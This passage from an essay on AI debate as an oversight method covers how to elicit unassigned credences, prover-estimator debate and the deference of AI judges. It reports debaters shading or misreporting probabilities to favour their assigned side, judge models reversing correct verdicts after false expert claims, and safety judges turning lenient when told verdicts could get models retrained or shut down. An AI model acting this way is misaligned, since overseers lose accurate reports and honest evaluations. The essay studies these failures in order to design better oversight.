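| List the factual claims | Defining the quantity and breaking it into parts | Only within recursive debates, by small models, with poor results |
| Ask fresh copies for credences before any copy has a side | Taking an expert's estimate before telling him who commissioned it | Carro and colleagues, for opinions |
| Assign sides and ask again | Comparing the parties' answers | Prasad and Nguyen, for the chance of winning, with no earlier answer to compare |
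| Swap the sides and repeat | – | Carro and colleagues, for persuasiveness |
| Record the side gap on each fact | Measuring the gap between assigned groups | Untested |
| Give the judge the unassigned credence and the range | Sensitivity analysis | Untested |
| Let the debaters argue values on that basis | Separating probabilities from values | Untested |

### Asking with and without a side

The person preparing the debate first separates facts from value judgments in the sentences the two sides are likely to use, and lists the factual claims. "The plant is safe enough" combines the probability of a leak with an opinion about how much safety is enough. In a debate about whether hospitals should give scarce ventilators to younger patients first, the factual claims include how many more years those patients would live. Whether extra years should count for more than an equal chance at a ventilator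 is a question of value. Both debaters should be able to add claims to the list, since a side that controlled it could leave out claims that hurt its case, such as the probability of a flood.

Next, fresh copies of the model read the evidence and give a credence for each claim. The prompt shouldn't mention the license or describe the judge, because when a prompt described a judge, the models Carro and colleagues tested often switched to the position the judge seemed to favor. If the answers vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of 25 copies has a standard error of 2 points, which is just enough to tell 0.14 from the threshold of 0.10. Half the copies should give the probability of a leak and half the probability of no leak, since a model's two answers often don't add up to 100%.

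The preparer then tells new copies which side to argue and privately asks them all the same question. Asking again after the closing speeches helps, as does recording any figure a debater gives the judge. Suppose the copies without a side say 0.14, and a copy arguing for the license says 0.09 in private and 0.05 in its speech. The drop from 0.14 to 0.09 looks like self-persuasion, and the further drop to 0.05 looks like misreporting.

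Swapping sides matters most when the debaters are different models. For example, model X might give 0.09 when it argues for the license, and model Y might give 0.21 when it argues against. After the swap, X gives 0.11 arguing against and Y gives 0.19 arguing for. Each model moved by 2 points, so the assigned sides account for 2 points of the original 12-point gap. The other 10 come from a disagreement between X and Y that existed before either had a side. Two copies of one model have no such disagreement, but the speaking order should still change. When Carro and colleagues let the second debater read the first one's speech in each round, the second debater had a significant advantage.

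### The licensing case with three credences

Suppose copies of one model give a leak an average probability of 0.14 when they have no side, 0.09 when they argue for the license and 0.21 when they argue against it. The side gap is 12 points. The two shifts are nearly equal in odds, although they are 5 points down and 7 up in probability. Arguing for the license multiplies the odds of a leak by about 0.61, and arguing against it multiplies them by about 1.63.

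The table shows what each figure implies if a plant that never leaks is worth +10. The last column gives the value of a leak, −10(1 − *p*)/*p*, at which licensing and refusing have equal expected value.

| Copies | Credence | Value of licensing if a leak is worth −90 | Break-even value of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing for the license | 0.09 | +1 | −101 |
| No side | 0.14 | −4 | −61 |
| Arguing against | 0.21 | −11 | −38 |

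The range crosses the threshold of 0.10, so the judge has to settle how often seals fail before hearing arguments about values. Otherwise a moving speech about the neighbors could sway that estimate.

The preparer can find out what the copies disagree about by asking each one for the probabilities that make up its estimate of a leak. Suppose they all put the probability of a cracked seal at 0.7 and the probability that containment fails at 0.5, but differ over what share of cracks the inspectors miss. Copies arguing for the license say 26%, copies arguing against it say 60%, and copies without a side say 40%. The probability of a leak is 0.35 times that share, so it reaches 0.10 when inspectors miss about 29% of cracks. The judge can then check inspection reports from similar plants to see whether inspectors miss more than that.

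If the reports support 40%, the judge can accept 0.14, and the debaters can argue about values instead of whether the plant is "safe". At 0.14, the license is worth granting only if a leak is less bad than −61, and the sponsor and the neighbors can openly disagree about whether it is. A debater who finds new evidence about the seals can still present it, but fresh copies should then read it and give a new credence.

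Some judges don't need the fact to decide, as long as the right figure is in the range. A judge who values a leak at −190 would refuse the license at every figure in the range, and one who values it at −30 would grant it at every figure.

### What a reported credence does to a judge

Giving the judge a number could do harm if the judge just adopts it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people four hard two-choice questions each, on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and let them consult an older OpenAI model. The participants knew the model was usually but not always right. The average probability they gave the model's answer rose from 0.53 before the conversation to 0.81 after it. They were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model.

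Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. These participants were less likely to follow the model's own answer and did better on the questions it got wrong. But their overall accuracy was not detectably better, and their final probabilities scored slightly worse on a quadratic rule. In a second study, people who checked a model's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

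This is a reason to have the judge write down a probability before seeing the credence report, and to present the arguments for high and low figures before the unassigned figure. A judge who already favors the plant could still treat 0.09 as the serious estimate and 0.21 as exaggeration, but the written probability at least lets a reviewer see where the judge started.

AI judges defer too, even when they can check the facts themselves. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) had four models judge whether an AI agent had completed a task. The judges could run code and query databases. When they were falsely told that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict, they reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. In most cases where a Claude judge changed a correct verdict, it had investigated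 and stated the right conclusion in its own words before overriding it.

A note moved the judge far more when it asserted a fault than when it asked the judge to check for one. "Definitely" had more effect than "might", and an expert's name had more effect than that of an earlier AI judge. A credence report should therefore read something like "copies without a side averaged 0.14, copies with sides gave 0.09 and 0.21, check how often inspectors miss cracks", and shouldn't attribute the 0.14 to an expert analysis. Researchers haven't tested this with probabilities. Cautious wording may also still sway the judge too much, since even a hedged remark from someone who admitted to skimming the work changed about one correct verdict in ten.

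Telling the judge to distrust earlier reviews protects its correct verdicts but also stops it from fixing some wrong ones. When Brown and colleagues added one such line for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of correct verdicts that a review overturned fell from 18% to 5%, but the share of wrong verdicts that it corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%. Suppose a judge is right in 80 cases out of 100 and receives a review contradicting every verdict. Without the warning, the reviews overturn about 14 correct verdicts and fix 6 wrong ones, leaving the judge right in 72 cases. With the warning, they overturn 4 and fix about 2, leaving it right in 78. If the judge instead received credence reports that were right more often than it was, the warning would make it discard useful information.

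### An accuracy reward and claims that never resolve

A developer could also try to reduce the shading itself by adding a score for accurate credences to the reward for winning. In the earlier example, where a win is worth 1 and the accuracy score is at most *M*, the pro-license debater does best by reporting 0.25/*M* below its credence. Keeping a debater with a credence of 0.14 from reporting less than 0.10 requires an *M* of at least 6.25.

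This assumes that somebody eventually scores every claim. If only a share *f* of the claims resolve, and the debater can't tell which, the expected score is worth only *fM* and the shading grows to 0.25/(*fM*):

| Share of claims that resolve | *M* needed to limit shading to 4 points | *M* needed to limit shading to 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.25 | 25 |
| One in four | 25 | 100 |
| One in ten | 62.5 | 250 |

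At the bottom of the table, winning is a tiny part of the reward, so training would probably teach the model more about forecasting than about arguing. The problem is worse if the debater can tell which claims will resolve, because it could then be honest about last year's inspection results and say whatever helps its side about the next 40 years.

The score depends on the outcome, so nobody can score a claim that never resolves, such as whether a plant that was refused a license would have leaked. A developer could substitute a human's opinion for the missing outcome, but the debater would then earn its reward by predicting that opinion. A statement like "a leak is worth −90" can't be scored either, because it isn't a forecast.

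One partial solution is to hold back some of the evidence. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a decision maker can strictly reward honest predictions of evidence that only the decision maker sees, because the expert's recommendation can't change that evidence. In the licensing case, the two sides disagree about the number of missed cracks, so a developer could hide a tenth of the inspection reports from the debaters and score their predictions of how many missed cracks the hidden reports contain. The method doesn't help with anything the reports leave out, such as how the containment would behave in a flood.

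### Prover-estimator debate

Another approach is to have one debater state probabilities. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) designed a debate in which a "prover" breaks its claim into subclaims and an "estimator" gives the probability that each is true.

Earlier debate designs were vulnerable to obfuscated arguments. In these designs, a debater attacks a false claim by pointing to the part that is wrong, so a dishonest opponent can win by splitting the claim into parts that nobody can check. For example, a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime and splits this into claims that each of many intervals contains no factor. A quick mathematical test shows that the number must have a factor, but finding it could take an impractical amount of computation, so the honest debater can't say which interval contains it.

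In prover-estimator debate, the honest side doesn't have to find it. Suppose the prover claims that the probability of a leak is below 0.10:

1. The estimator gives this claim a 40% chance of being true.
2. The prover offers three subclaims. The probability of a cracked seal is at most 0.7, inspectors miss at most 28% of cracks, and containment fails at most half the time. If all three are true, the probability of a leak is at most 0.098.
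3. The estimator gives the subclaims 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9. If they are independent, all three are true with a probability of about 0.41, which fits the 0.40 it started with.
4. The prover picks the subclaim where it thinks the estimator is most wrong, here the one about missed cracks, and says that 0.5 is too low.
5. A human judge checks the records. If the subclaim is true, the prover gains 0.5 and the estimator loses 0.5. If it is false, the estimator gains 0.5.

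If the estimator had first said 0.10 and then given the same three figures, the prover could also have said "too low" at the third step and collected a reward proportional to the gap between 0.10 and 0.41. The estimator's probabilities therefore have to agree with one another as well as with the human judge.

The estimator has a reason to understate its probability at the start. The prover gets a small opening reward that grows with the probability the estimator gives to the prover's answer, and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The rules counter this by making later rewards larger. With three necessary subclaims and one split, the opening reward has a weight of 1/9, the consistency check 1/3 and the human check 1. If the main claim is true and the prover knows all the answers, an estimator that states 0.90 when it should state 1 saves about 0.011 at the start but loses at least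 0.033 later. Understating the subclaims too can delay this loss but not reduce it.

The incentives also protect the estimator from obfuscation. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which, so the estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover picks one, and unless it picks the false one, the estimator's probability for that subclaim is off by only 0.1. If the prover tries the trick again one level down, the error shrinks to about 0.01, so the prover gains very little from an obscure argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can defend itself this way, on average over many questions, with somewhat more computation than the prover uses, as long as each claim is split into only a few subclaims.

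An honest prover can lose if its argument is fragile. The proof that honesty wins requires stability, which means small errors in the subclaims can't greatly affect the conclusion. The claim that most studies support a drug is stable if two thirds of them do, since a few bad studies won't change the majority. An argument with 100 necessary steps isn't stable, because if each step has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 63% chance that at least one is. The estimator can defeat such an argument even when it is correct. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, whose definition of stability didn't support the proof.

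In the design's last round, a copy of the prover answers without seeing the debate, so it can't adjust its answer to suit the argument. The procedure for the licensing case includes the same precaution. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest that practical experiments have both debaters read an argument step by step and compare the probabilities they give to each step.

The theory hasn't yet worked well in training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on questions about long passages. They scored the estimator on its squared error, using two larger models in place of the human judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 60% and its squared error kept fluctuating. The prover barely changed, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou don't regard this as a refutation, since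 their models were small and their debates shallow. Training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days. But they think the theory's incentives may be hard for this kind of training to learn, whatever the size of the model.

Even if training worked, the last step would still depend on the human judge being right. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers it an open problem whether an estimator could block questions that exploit systematic human errors. If most people underestimate how often inspectors miss cracks, and records are sparse, a prover could steer every debate toward that question.

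### When the unassigned credence misleads

A copy of the model that hasn't been assigned a side can still guess how its answer will be used. *Context Over Content* (2026) tested three AI judges that rated the safety of other models' answers. Telling the judges that a bad verdict could get a model retrained or shut down made them more lenient. So did telling them that the verdict would affect deployment, which the researchers had expected to make them stricter. A model that reads 300 pages of inspection records from a plant awaiting a license may well work out that its estimate of the chance of a leak will affect the licensing decision.

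The preparer can test for this by telling some copies that the figure is for an insurance premium, others that it is for a maintenance budget, and others that it is for the license. If the average stays near 0.14, the purpose probably doesn't matter much. If it falls to 0.09 for the license, the judge should see both figures. Nobody appears to have tried this with a debater's credences.

Training to win could also change the answers of copies that have no side, so the developer should compare those copies' answers before and after training. A drop from 0.14 to 0.09 would be a warning, although the model might have become better at reading inspection records. Guan and Hou gave the prover and the estimator separate parameters. A developer could likewise use separate parameters for the model that supplies the unassigned credence, and never reward that model for winning.

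The side gap can't reveal an error that every copy shares. Say the evidence supports 0.14, but the model underrates small cracks and gives 0.06 without a side. If sides change its odds by the same factors as before, the assigned copies give about 0.04 and 0.09. Both are below the threshold, so the judge grants a license that costs the public 4 units. The side gap is only 5 points, which makes these figures look more reliable than the ones that crossed the threshold. A model from another developer might not share the error, but models learn from much of the same text. Seed questions about plants with known histories and an estimate from a human engineer are better checks.

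### The case for advocacy alone

Eliciting credences from AI debaters might be unnecessary, since each debater has an opponent whose job is to expose false claims. If a debater calls a leak very unlikely, the opponent can quote a report of two cracked seals. Courts similarly rely on opposing lawyers to challenge each other's claims, and don't ask them for their private credences.

The evidence for this view comes from experiments with questions that have a known answer. As Carro and colleagues summarize them, Khan and coauthors found in 2024 that debates between stronger models led weaker judges to more accurate answers, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved accuracy further. Kenton and coauthors found something similar the same year. Michael and coauthors earlier found that judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser when the debaters could see a text that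 the judge couldn't. Recchia and colleagues add that when Khan's team used a single adviser arguing for one answer, a stronger adviser made the judges less accurate because the judges agreed with it more often. This suggests that much of the benefit of debate comes from rebuttal.

Stated credences also have problems that speeches don't. A judge may defer to a number too readily, and many of the claims behind it can't be scored. The confidence figures that Prasad and Nguyen collected from opposing debaters added up to far more than 100%, so a debater's numbers may be mostly noise.

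The comparison with a single adviser overstates debate's advantage, though. In those experiments, the researchers made the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with it was right only 50% of the time. When the adviser chooses its own answer, as it did in the study by Recchia and colleagues, a judge who always agrees with a model that is right 75% of the time is also right 75% of the time. They write that this baseline was harder to beat reliably in both their study and Kenton's.

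Rebuttal alone is probably enough when the question is whether something happened and the documents contain the answer. But the licensing decision changes at a probability of 0.10, and a good rebuttal about cracked seals can convince a judge that leaks are a serious danger without showing whether their probability is 0.07 or 0.14. The judge still needs a figure, and without estimates from copies of the model that aren't assigned a side, the judge has only the figures the debaters chose to put in their speeches.
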